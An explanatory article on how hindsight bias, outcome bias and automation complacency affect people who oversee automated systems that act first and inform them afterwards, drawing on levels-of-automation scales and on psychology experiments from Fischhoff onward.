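# Hindsight bias and complacency when automated systems act first and inform people afterwards

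## What does it mean for a system to act first and inform people afterwards?

An *act-first system* is an automated system that acts without asking anyone and then sends a message about it. For example, a building's security system locks the doors at a set hour and notifies the guards. A bank's fraud software blocks a payment card, and the customer gets a text a few seconds later. The message is an *after-the-fact notice*, which describes what the system did and sometimes the reason and the result. The *overseer* is the person responsible for checking and correcting the system's actions.

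The arrangement raises two worries about the overseer. An overseer who learns of an action and its result at the same time may feel that the result was easy to predict, even if nobody would have predicted it beforehand. And because the action is already over, the overseer may not examine the decision behind it closely. Psychologists studied both tendencies long before act-first systems became common, but the idea that these systems encourage them is much newer.

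### Levels of automation

Researchers describe the split of work between people and machines by its *level of automation*: how much of a decision and its execution the machine does rather than the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a fully autonomous vehicle was out of reach at the time, so Sheridan and Verplank mapped the arrangements in between, where a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and later authors mostly copy a condensed list like this one:

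| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" |
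| 8 | The computer acts and "informs the human only if asked" |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human "only if it, the computer, decides to" |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 7 is the plainest form of the act-first system. The computer "necessarily" informs people after it acts, whereas at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at level 9 the software determines whether they are told at all. The wording varies slightly between authors. An article on air traffic control from SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes level 7 as a computer that "chooses a method, executes and necessarily informs the human", which makes it explicit that the machine chooses the method as well as carrying it out.

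The 1978 table was more detailed than the list. According to Johnson and colleagues, it ran to three pages, with one column for what the person does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them. Its steps included requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. An act-first system skips the approval step and tells the person after starting the action.

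The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it more broadly, to whole activities by teams of people and machines, and Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The limit matters here because no single level describes a system that asks permission for a job as a whole and then acts first on every step within it.

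Johnson and colleagues doubt that the scale's levels form a true order. A computer that only filters the options looks less automated than one that picks among them, but the filter may influence the outcome more if the person has no other way of learning what the options are. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, and proposes rating automation and human control separately, with the aim of making both high. Separate ratings are useful for act-first systems because two systems at level 7 can leave people with different amounts of control. One might lock a door that a guard can reopen with a button, while another sends money abroad that nobody can get back.

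Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) offer a shorter, five-level scheme in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*. The machine can do one of five things: offer options, execute with human approval, execute if no human vetoes, "execute and then inform", or execute fully automatically without informing anyone. They took most of these levels from a 1987 scheme by Mica Endsley and the fourth from a 2006 work by Weyer. At the fourth level, they write, the operator no longer plays an active role but still knows what the system does. They separate this level from full automation because they drew a new level wherever the change would affect how people see the arrangement and whom they hold responsible. They did not measure whether people who receive notices catch more errors than people who receive none.

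### Four arrangements at one door

Van Rooy illustrates "executes and then informs" with a security system that locks a building's doors at a set time and then notifies security personnel.

| Arrangement | Ten-level scale | Five-level scheme | At the doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for approval | 5 | 2 | At 22:00 the guard gets a request to lock up, and the doors stay open until the guard agrees |
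| Acts unless vetoed | 6 | 3 | At 21:50 the guard gets a warning, and the doors lock at 22:00 unless the guard cancels |
| Acts, then reports | 7 | 4 | The doors lock at 22:00 and the guard gets a message |
| Acts silently | 10 | 5 | The doors lock at 22:00 and nobody gets a message |

Consider what happens if the guard is not paying attention. Under approval, the doors stay open all night. Under a veto rule they lock, and the guard has missed the chance to stop it. In an act-first system the guard's attention makes no difference to whether the doors lock. It only affects how long they stay locked if locking them was a mistake. With a silent system the guard finds out when someone starts banging on the glass. (Levels 8 and 9 of the longer scale can turn into silence too, if nobody asks or the software sends nothing.)

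A timed lock is also about as predictable as a machine can be. Simmler and Frischknecht treat this as a separate matter, which they call technical autonomy. It covers whether a person can trace how the system gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system learns, and whether it draws on outside data or other systems. A timed lock scores at the bottom, while software that learned from years of badge records when to lock which door could score high, but both would still act first and inform people afterwards. The guard who says of the timer, "I knew it would lock at ten," is right. A feeling of having known all along can mislead only when there was real uncertainty beforehand.

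Notices also vary in content. A notice may give only the action ("east door locked, 22:00"), or it may add the reason, such as closing time or an unrecognised badge, and the result, such as a visitor still being inside. When Johnson and colleagues reworked the Sheridan-Verplank table, they listed what to tell, when, whom and how as separate matters on which the computer depends on people. They also listed what a person needs from the computer, including the reasoning behind a decision, its confidence level and the status of the action. An overseer has little to examine in a bare record of the action. Including the reason gives them something to disagree with, though it may also make the decision sound better than it was.

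A system that informs people after it acts may do so before or after the result is known. Suppose the guard reads at 22:01 that the east door has locked. Nobody yet knows whether anyone is trapped, so the guard can still ask whether locking it was sensible, predict what will happen, or open it again. If the same message arrives at 07:00 with the news that a visitor spent the night in the lobby, the guard never gets to consider the decision without knowing how it turned out. A system that reports before the consequences unfold therefore puts its overseer in a different position from one that reports afterwards, although both are at level 7.

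Sometimes a system informs people at the same moment it acts. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) surveyed software in which people and machines share the work of exploring data through charts. The highest level of automation it observed was acting and then informing the human. Its example is Voyager, which works out the full specification of a chart and presents it to the user. The chart is at once the action, the notice and the result, and a user who dislikes it loses very little.

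### Why designers let systems act first

The most obvious reason for a system to act first is that there may be no time to ask. A ground proximity warning system in an aircraft alerts the crew that they are flying towards terrain and leaves the flying to them. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on fighter jets, takes control if the pilot does not. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), a paper about an AI tool for executive coaches, uses this system to illustrate level 7. It justifies the choice as a trade-off between human performance, the reliability of the automation and the cost of the consequences. A disoriented or unconscious pilot cannot answer a request for approval, and a pilot who can answer may do so too late to avoid a crash.

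The fit with level 7 is a little loose, because the pilot had the chance to pull up before the system stepped in. The notice is also unusual, because a conscious pilot feels the manoeuvre and sees almost at once that the aircraft has missed the ground. That leaves hardly any time to judge the action without knowing its outcome.

The blocked bank card is a less dramatic case. A thief with stolen card details can make several payments in a few minutes, while the customer may be asleep or on a plane. If the bank blocks the card wrongly, the customer faces an awkward moment at a till and a phone call. If it waits for an answer and the payments were fraudulent, a lot of money may be gone. The block is also easy to lift, so the bank can reasonably act on a suspicion that would not justify anything permanent. The text message in effect lets the customer oversee that one decision, and the customer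 often knows something the bank does not, such as who was holding the card.

Asking a person first has drawbacks even when there is time for it. A guard who had to approve every door in a large building each night would soon press the button without looking. A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They can do a great deal between messages to the user.

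Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, acknowledge that high automation with little human involvement can be acceptable, and even beneficial, when stakes are low or time is short. But they argue that designers often automate a decision when they meant to support the person making it. When the system does the analysis and makes the choice, the person can become a passive supervisor who starts from the system's answer and reasons backwards to make sense of it. They ran no experiment of their own to test this argument. Most of their discussion concerns systems that recommend something and wait, but an overseer who is informed afterwards also has to reason backwards, from an action the system has already taken.

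### Van Rooy's proposal

Four effects from psychology bear on that overseer, and they are easy to mix up.

*Hindsight bias* is judging an event as more predictable or inevitable after learning its outcome than one would have beforehand. *Outcome bias* is rating the quality of a decision by its result, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. Suppose a visitor gets locked in. A guard shows hindsight bias if he says this was bound to happen but would have called it unlikely beforehand. He shows outcome bias if he thought the locking rule sensible for a year and now calls it reckless, having learned nothing new about it except that it went wrong once.

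*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes call for. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A complacent guard stops opening the messages, while a guard with automation bias opens one, reads that the building is empty, and ignores the light on the third floor.

Van Rooy (2024) links some of these effects to particular levels of automation in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, published in *Data & Policy*. He uses Simmler and Frischknecht's five levels but argues that researchers who design such schemes tend to focus on technical function and neglect how people think. He therefore adds the distinction in Daniel Kahneman's work between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and names the biases he considers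 most likely at each level. For example, a policy maker choosing from a list of options may fix on the first one, and a policy maker who holds only a veto may not use it for fear of being blamed for intervening. For systems that execute and then inform, he names hindsight bias and automation bias.

In Van Rooy's example, an automated system puts a new vaccination strategy into effect and then informs policy makers. They may come to believe that they had anticipated the strategy's success or failure. Or they may not scrutinise the strategy at all, because they assume that the system does not make mistakes. Van Rooy classes this lack of scrutiny as automation bias, though by the definitions above much of it is complacency.

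Van Rooy holds that hindsight bias is more likely at higher levels of automation because people were not directly involved in the decision. Once they know the outcome, they may believe that they would have predicted it or decided differently. He expects less of this certainty when a decision needs their active input and they see its consequences more directly. He also expects automation bias to grow as the level rises, particularly where systems act on their own. He cites no study that compares hindsight bias across levels, so the claim still needs to be tested in experiments. In his own scheme, automation bias also appears at the level where the machine waits for human approval, so asking first evidently does not fully protect against it.

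Van Rooy proposes two main remedies. The first, *post-decision analysis*, is a structured review, after a decision has been carried out, that compares what people expected with what happened. He thinks that showing the differences can counter hindsight bias. This requires that somebody had an expectation, and policy makers who first hear of a vaccination strategy after its launch may never have formed one. The second, a *critical questioning prompt*, is a question meant to make the overseer examine reasons, evidence and alternatives. Van Rooy wants such prompts to push decision-makers to evaluate what the system did instead of simply accepting it. He also proposes regular updates and summaries, so that people do not forget the system's work between notices. The two works he cites in support of the remedies are reviews of research on automation bias, so only his own reasoning supports using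 post-decision analysis against hindsight bias.

The paper is conceptual and contains no data. The vaccination programme is invented, and Van Rooy grants that some of his examples at the higher levels are still in the future. He discusses two real failures, the Dutch childcare allowance scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which automated systems pursued people suspected of benefit fraud without proper oversight. But he places both at the fully automated level, where the system informs nobody, so neither shows how officials behave when a system notifies them.

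## Why does an outcome look predictable once it is known?

If Van Rooy's policy makers came to believe that they had foreseen the vaccination strategy's success, they would be showing hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured since the 1970s. *Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter puts the August chance at 80% or more, because the voter can no longer recapture how uncertain the outcome felt then.

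### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments come from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know and asked them how probable each of four outcomes was. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought on ground that suited them, against commanders used to war on the plains.

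Fischhoff split the readers at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. For each of the other four he added a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probabilities in the light of the passage. These are the mean estimates for the war, from English-speaking students in groups of 20:

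| Outcome | Readers who got no outcome | Readers who learned that it "happened" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff used four events and ran two of them twice with different students, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The British victory produced the largest rise, and the smallest was 3.6 points. He called the tendency "creeping determinism", although only 2.1% of the readers who had learned an outcome rated it 100% certain.

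The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

To test whether people can set an outcome aside if they try, Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which he told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of people who really did not know. The uninformed group came from the first experiment, which makes the comparison a little weaker. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure differed significantly from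 the original 10.8, so the instruction to ignore the outcome did little.

### Two ways to measure the bias

Psychologists call Fischhoff's method the *hypothetical design*. It compares people who know the outcome with other people who do not, and the measure is a simple subtraction:

bias = mean hindsight estimate − mean foresight estimate

For the British victory that is 57.2 − 33.8, or 23.4 percentage points.

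In the *memory design*, people give an estimate, learn the outcome and then try to recall their estimate. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used it to study President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

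The plain difference between the recalled and the original estimate is one possible score. But a person who started at 90% has less room to drift towards 100% than a person who started at 40%, so it can be more useful to express the drift as a share of the available distance:

shift = (recalled − original) ÷ (outcome − original)

The outcome counts as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone originally said 40%, the event happened, and the person now recalls having said 55%. The estimate has moved 15 of a possible 60 points towards the outcome, so the score is 15/60 = 0.25. A score of 0 means accurate recall, 1 means that the person recalls having been certain of the outcome, and a negative score means that the memory has moved away from the outcome. A small memory error can produce a large score when the original estimate was close to the outcome. If the event happened,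 a person who said 98% and recalls 94% scores −2 for an error of four points, and the score for a person who said 100% is undefined because the divisor is zero.

The memory design can show that a particular person has misremembered, but the hypothetical design can only show that one group gives higher estimates than another, since nobody knows what an informed reader would have said without the outcome. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, compare the hypothetical design to the work of historians, who usually judge events they never forecast. Their example is Robert Scott, who died with his companions on the way back from the South Pole in 1912. The historian Roland Huntford later faulted many of Scott's decisions. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, compared the expedition's weather records with modern Antarctic data and concluded that the plan would have worked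 in a normal year but failed because of an extremely rare cold spell. Huntford never made a forecast in 1911, so nobody can measure how much knowing the ending influenced his verdict.

An overseer who first hears of an action together with its result is in the historian's position.

### How large is it?

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, combined both designs. Ninety participants read short scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical and it becomes either stronger or weaker. Under hindsight instructions, participants were told the actual outcome but had to answer as if they did not know it, while under foresight instructions they were not told. The mean estimate for the actual outcome was about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight,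 which is what one would expect from people who have no idea which outcome will happen.

To compare studies, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The result is called *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Salmen and colleagues found a *d* of 0.36 when they compared different people and 0.52 when they compared the same people before and after learning the outcome.

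Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found the bias again. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the average effect as 0.60 in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In their other replication, with 608 people, Chen and colleagues found that knowing the outcome also affected judgements about future results. FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that effect as 0.40.

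In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) report a replication that they preregistered, recording their methods and planned analysis before they collected data. They tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight estimates. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was 0.12. (The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is not centred on 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) If they split the sample into five groups as Fischhoff did, each had about 86 people. Comparing groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 nearly every time but would usually miss one of 0.12. The result is therefore real evidence against a large effect in this task, but only weak evidence against a small one. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024, but describes it in almost the same words as the Brazilian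 study, so the two may share their data.

Hindsight bias is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, says that later studies found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It is less clear how much the bias varies with experience. A 1991 meta-analysis of 128 studies by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task. Hertwig and colleagues put the size of the correlation between familiarity and bias at 0.42. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which used more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relationship between expertise and bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that experience helps mainly where people get clear and frequent feedback on their predictions. In one study they describe, baseball players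 swung a real bat at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would land, saw the result and then tried to recall their prediction. Expert players showed less bias than novices.

### Judging other people's performance

Nobody knows how likely each outcome of the Gurkha war was, because, as Fischhoff points out, there is no agreed way to assign a probability to a unique event. His experiments therefore show that two groups disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

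An experiment at the California Institute of Technology avoids this problem because it asked for estimates that could be checked against a correct answer. As Caltech describes it, one group of volunteers, the performers, looked at blurry photographs and guessed which of them contained a person. A second group, the evaluators, estimated how many performers had got each picture right. Some evaluators saw a clear version of the photograph first, which led them to greatly overestimate that number.

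The researchers also tracked where people looked, and found that evaluators were more biased when they looked at different parts of a picture than the performers did. Someone who already knows where the person is standing has no reason to search the rest of the picture, so they don't find out how confusing it is. The same may be true of an overseer who reads that the system missed a warning sign and then looks at the records, because the sign is easy to find once the overseer knows which one it was.

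### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Researchers now distinguish three components of hindsight bias, which they measure in different ways.

| Component | Typical thought | How researchers measure it | Needs an earlier forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | They compare a recalled estimate with the recorded one | Yes |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | They ask for probabilities, or for agreement that no other outcome was possible | No |
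| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | They ask whether the person could tell how things would turn out | No |

Under this division, Fischhoff's 1975 experiments measured inevitability, and the Nixon study measured memory distortion. Inevitability is a belief about the world, while foreseeability is a belief about oneself, so a guard may think a timed lock was bound to trap someone eventually and still admit that this had never occurred to him.

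Researchers disagree about how independent the components are. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, follow earlier researchers in treating them as separate effects that can occur alone or together. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and think that people who hold a belief at a higher level tend to hold the lower ones too. For example, people who are convinced they knew Obama would win are also likely to think he had to win. Roese and Vohs acknowledge that few studies have tested this arrangement.

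The guard learns at 07:00 that the east door locked on time and that a visitor spent the night in the lobby. He never estimated the chance of this, so he has no estimate to misremember. He can still feel that it was inevitable or that he could have predicted it. Someone in his position may be forming a first opinion from the outcome rather than revising an earlier one.

The guard's memory of the facts may also change, even if he made no forecast. In a study by Carli that Roese and Vohs describe, participants read one of two versions of a romantic encounter, only one of which ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. The guard might remember the lobby as busier at closing time than it was. This differs from the memory component, which concerns a person's own earlier judgement, but it would strengthen the other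 two components.

### What happens in the mind

#### Memory updating

The most detailed account of the memory component is the RAFT model ("reconstruction after feedback with take the best"). It assumes that people who cannot retrieve an earlier judgement reconstruct it from what they know now. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of Peter, a German colleague who bet before the 2000 US presidential election that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush and later remembered having picked Bush.

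In the model, Peter checks clues from the most to the least useful and stops at the first one that separates the candidates.

1. The first clue is which party will better maintain prosperity. Peter does not know, so he moves on.
2. The second is charisma. Peter thinks that Gore lacks it but has no view on Bush, so this does not settle the matter either.
3. The third is whether a candidate is the sitting president. Neither is.
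4. The fourth is which candidate belongs to the party in power. That is Gore, so Peter picks Gore.

Then Bush wins. The news fills a gap in what Peter knows, and he now thinks of Bush as charismatic, but it does not overwrite his memory of the bet. When somebody asks whom he picked, he has forgotten, so he goes through the list again. This time he stops at charisma, which points to Bush, and he concludes that he must have picked Bush.

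In this model, the outcome causes bias by filling gaps in a person's knowledge. Hertwig and colleagues found in computer simulations that the more someone knew beforehand, the smaller the bias was. Even false knowledge could reduce it, presumably because a wrong belief also fills a gap. An overseer who knew little about a case before the system acted would have many gaps for the outcome to fill.

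The experiment by Salmen and colleagues is hard for accounts of this kind to explain, because they suggest that a person who has absorbed an outcome cannot easily return to an unbiased view. Each participant judged one scenario under foresight instructions first and another under hindsight instructions first. When hindsight instructions came first, the mean estimate was 59% while the outcome was on the page. It fell to 49% when the same scenario came back a moment later without the outcome, about the same as for people who had never seen it. Salmen and colleagues think that participants took the prominent outcome as a hint to use it and its removal as a hint not to.

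Two weeks later, 64 of the participants answered again under foresight instructions. Their estimates averaged 63% for scenarios they had last judged in hindsight and 54% for those they had last judged in foresight. By then, their last answer seemed to matter more than knowing the outcome. Participants may have produced the drop from 59% to 49% by working out what a foresight answer ought to look like, without feeling uncertain again. The researchers had explained hindsight bias to them beforehand, and the second set of instructions asked them to try not to use the outcome.

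#### Causal sense-making

People also look for a cause when they learn how something ended, and a good explanation makes the ending look inevitable. Blank and Nestler (2007), in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, call this causal model theory and discuss it alongside two memory models, including RAFT. Causal model theory suits the hypothetical design better because it does not require an earlier judgement.

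Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards. Someone who traces the path from the exit to the entrance does not notice the turnings where a person coming the other way could have got lost. Roese and Vohs cite a similar point by Robyn Dawes. People thinking about the future understand that many causes can combine to produce many results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred, search for what led to it, and overlook the role of chance.

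Several findings fit this account. Events that have a simple explanation afterwards produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. Thinking about how things might have gone differently can also increase the bias, if the thought supplies a cause. For example, "She would have won if she had trained harder" explains why she lost. In an experiment on road accidents by Roese and others, people who saw a computer animation showed more than twice as much bias as people who were given text and a diagram. An after-the-fact notice that gives the system's reason and the result together also provides a ready-made explanation, so by this account it might make the result feel more inevitable, though none of these experiments used such notices.

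Hindsight can also distort people's sense of when something became obvious. Fessel, Epstude and Roese had participants repeatedly estimate the likelihood of an outcome as they watched or read about a sequence of events. When the participants later tried to recreate their estimates, they remembered the pattern well, including how quickly their confidence had grown, but they placed each increase earlier than it had occurred. The sequences in one of the experiments lasted less than a minute. If people make the same error with longer events, an overseer who correctly identifies warning signs could still be wrong about whether anyone could have recognized them in time.

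#### Ease mistaken for foresight

The third mechanism is that people may take the ease of explaining an outcome as a sign that it would have been easy to predict. In experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and others, which Roese and Vohs review, some participants had to think of two reasons for what had happened and others had to think of ten. Ten reasons are harder to think of than two, and the participants who produced ten showed less hindsight bias, even though they had more arguments for the outcome.

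The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. This is good evidence that the feeling itself matters as well as the content of the reasons. Roese and Vohs connect this mechanism mainly with foreseeability. They suspect it also contributes to the effect of animations, since a sharp and fluent presentation is easy to follow.

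### When surprise weakens or reverses the effect

Hindsight bias seems to be stronger for surprising outcomes in Fischhoff's data, although surprise might be expected to make it harder for people to feel that they knew something all along. The less likely an outcome had looked to uninformed readers, the more a report of it multiplied the odds that informed readers gave it. Part of this may be an artifact of the arithmetic, because the uninformed readers' estimate enters both of the quantities that Fischhoff correlated, and chance errors in it would push them in opposite directions.

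According to Roese and Vohs, the effect of surprise on hindsight bias depends on whether people can explain the result. A surprising result makes people search for causes. If they find a coherent explanation, the bias can be stronger than it would have been for an unsurprising one. If they don't, they remain surprised and may say they could never have seen it coming. For example, a guard who finds that the door trapped a visitor because the timer was still set to winter hours may soon think the accident was obvious. If the door locks at a strange hour and nobody can find out why, he is more likely to stay puzzled.

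People's stake in an outcome also affects hindsight bias. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment by Nestler, Blank and Egloff in which participants made a fictitious loss on a risky share purchase and afterwards rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had before, the reverse of hindsight bias. A study of manufacturing workers found less hindsight bias among those who had lost their jobs than among colleagues who had kept theirs. But after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

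One possible explanation is how much control people had over the outcome. People who had some control over a bad result can avoid blame by saying that nobody could have foreseen it. Bystanders, such as voters or sports fans, have no blame to avoid and can take credit for having known. The components of hindsight bias may also move in opposite directions, so that the same person finds a loss more inevitable but less foreseeable. Groß and Bayen acknowledge that studies that tried to link these shifts to people's feelings have been inconclusive.

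It is hard to say whether the overseer of an act-first system will later see an outcome as predictable, because the overseer is a bystander when the system acts but is responsible for checking it. A guard who expects criticism may say that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, while a colleague from another shift may say it was obvious.

### Is it only a side effect of learning?

Fischhoff himself raises a common objection, that people ought to know more after an event than before it. For example, a judge who has studied four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won, might put their chance of winning another at 50%. After learning that they won a fifth such war, the judge can reasonably raise the estimate for the next one to three in five, or 60%.

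Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in another paper called *Hindsight bias*, build on this to explain why the bias exists. Their RAFT model explains Peter's mistake, and they see the updating in it as useful because memory would work less well if people kept every outdated belief just to remember accurately how wrong they had been. The working-paper version of *Hindsight Bias* reports that people's knowledge shifted towards the feedback they received, and that the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which either hindsight bias or its reverse occurred.

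In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) conclude that hindsight bias and knowledge updating are closely linked. They tested 300 people on the sugar content of foods. Participants gave estimates, learned some of the true values, tried to recall their estimates and then judged new foods. The study replicated the main results of earlier work by Groß and others on the populations of countries. In that work, people's recalled estimates drifted towards the true populations even when they had learned only those of other countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved.

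This account convincingly explains much of the memory component, but it does not make the recalled estimate correct. The judge who now says 60% for the next war would be wrong to claim that 60% was the right figure before the fifth war, or to criticise a general for having planned on 50%. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction with the example of a patient whose new X-ray shows a tumour. Her current doctor should use the new image to treat her, but a court should not use it to decide what an earlier doctor ought to have seen in an older image that looked normal to the unaided eye.

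The benefit also depends on what there is to learn. Knowing the sugar content of one breakfast cereal helps people estimate that of the next, and both stay the same from day to day. A single trapped visitor is much less informative about how often the timer will trap people, especially if the cause was an unusual coincidence. An overseer who moves from "unlikely" to "obvious" after one night has inferred too much from it.

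It is less certain whether the bias damages later decisions. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them have little reason to revise the rules they use to predict the future. Roese and Vohs add that feeling one knew it all along breeds overconfidence. They cite a study of bets on horse races in which participants nudged towards hindsight bias by the experimenters became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. But Silverstein, who set out to test the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025), states that researchers had long speculated about such an effect without empirical evidence for it. That is hard to reconcile with the betting study, unless one doubts that hindsight bias caused the change in participants' confidence.

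## How does the result change what people think of the system's decision?

Learning a result can also change how people rate the decision behind it, even if they remember the odds perfectly. This effect, called outcome bias, is hard to tell apart from hindsight bias in everyday life, because anyone who comes to believe that a bad result was likely has a fair reason to criticise the decision to risk it. Psychologists separate the two by telling participants the odds, so that the probability is fixed and only the rating of the decision can change.

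### A decision with stated odds

In the standard case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave this case and 14 other medical decisions to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), after being reminded to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs, a good result added 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, because each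 student rated both versions of a case and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, because a reader of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than the text reveals. In one gamble, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings when he turned it down. People rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have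 won.

Their last experiment is the closest to an overseer's position, because it asked people whether they would let someone else keep deciding for them. Students in a class on decision making imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmate who drew black and lost had therefore decided better than the one who drew red and won. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing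 and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that this bias occurs because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When they had people rate the importance of each argument, they found such a shift for physicians' decisions but not for patients' decisions, so it can explain only part of the bias.

Philosophers have a related puzzle about blame. Two drunk drivers skid on ice into a tree, but one hits a child on the way. Most people blame that driver more, although both were equally reckless. Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that people evolved to treat harm as a sign of what someone intended or believed, since intentions are hard to observe and easy to lie about. If so, the reaction persists even when people know exactly what the driver was thinking, which would explain why the students' good intentions did not protect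 them. Levy admits the account is somewhat speculative, and it may not apply to software because it concerns blame between people.

### The replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the effect's size reliably. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered online replication with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version of the bypass case.

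| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, at least for this one scenario. Every version included an outcome, so we can't tell from these figures whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

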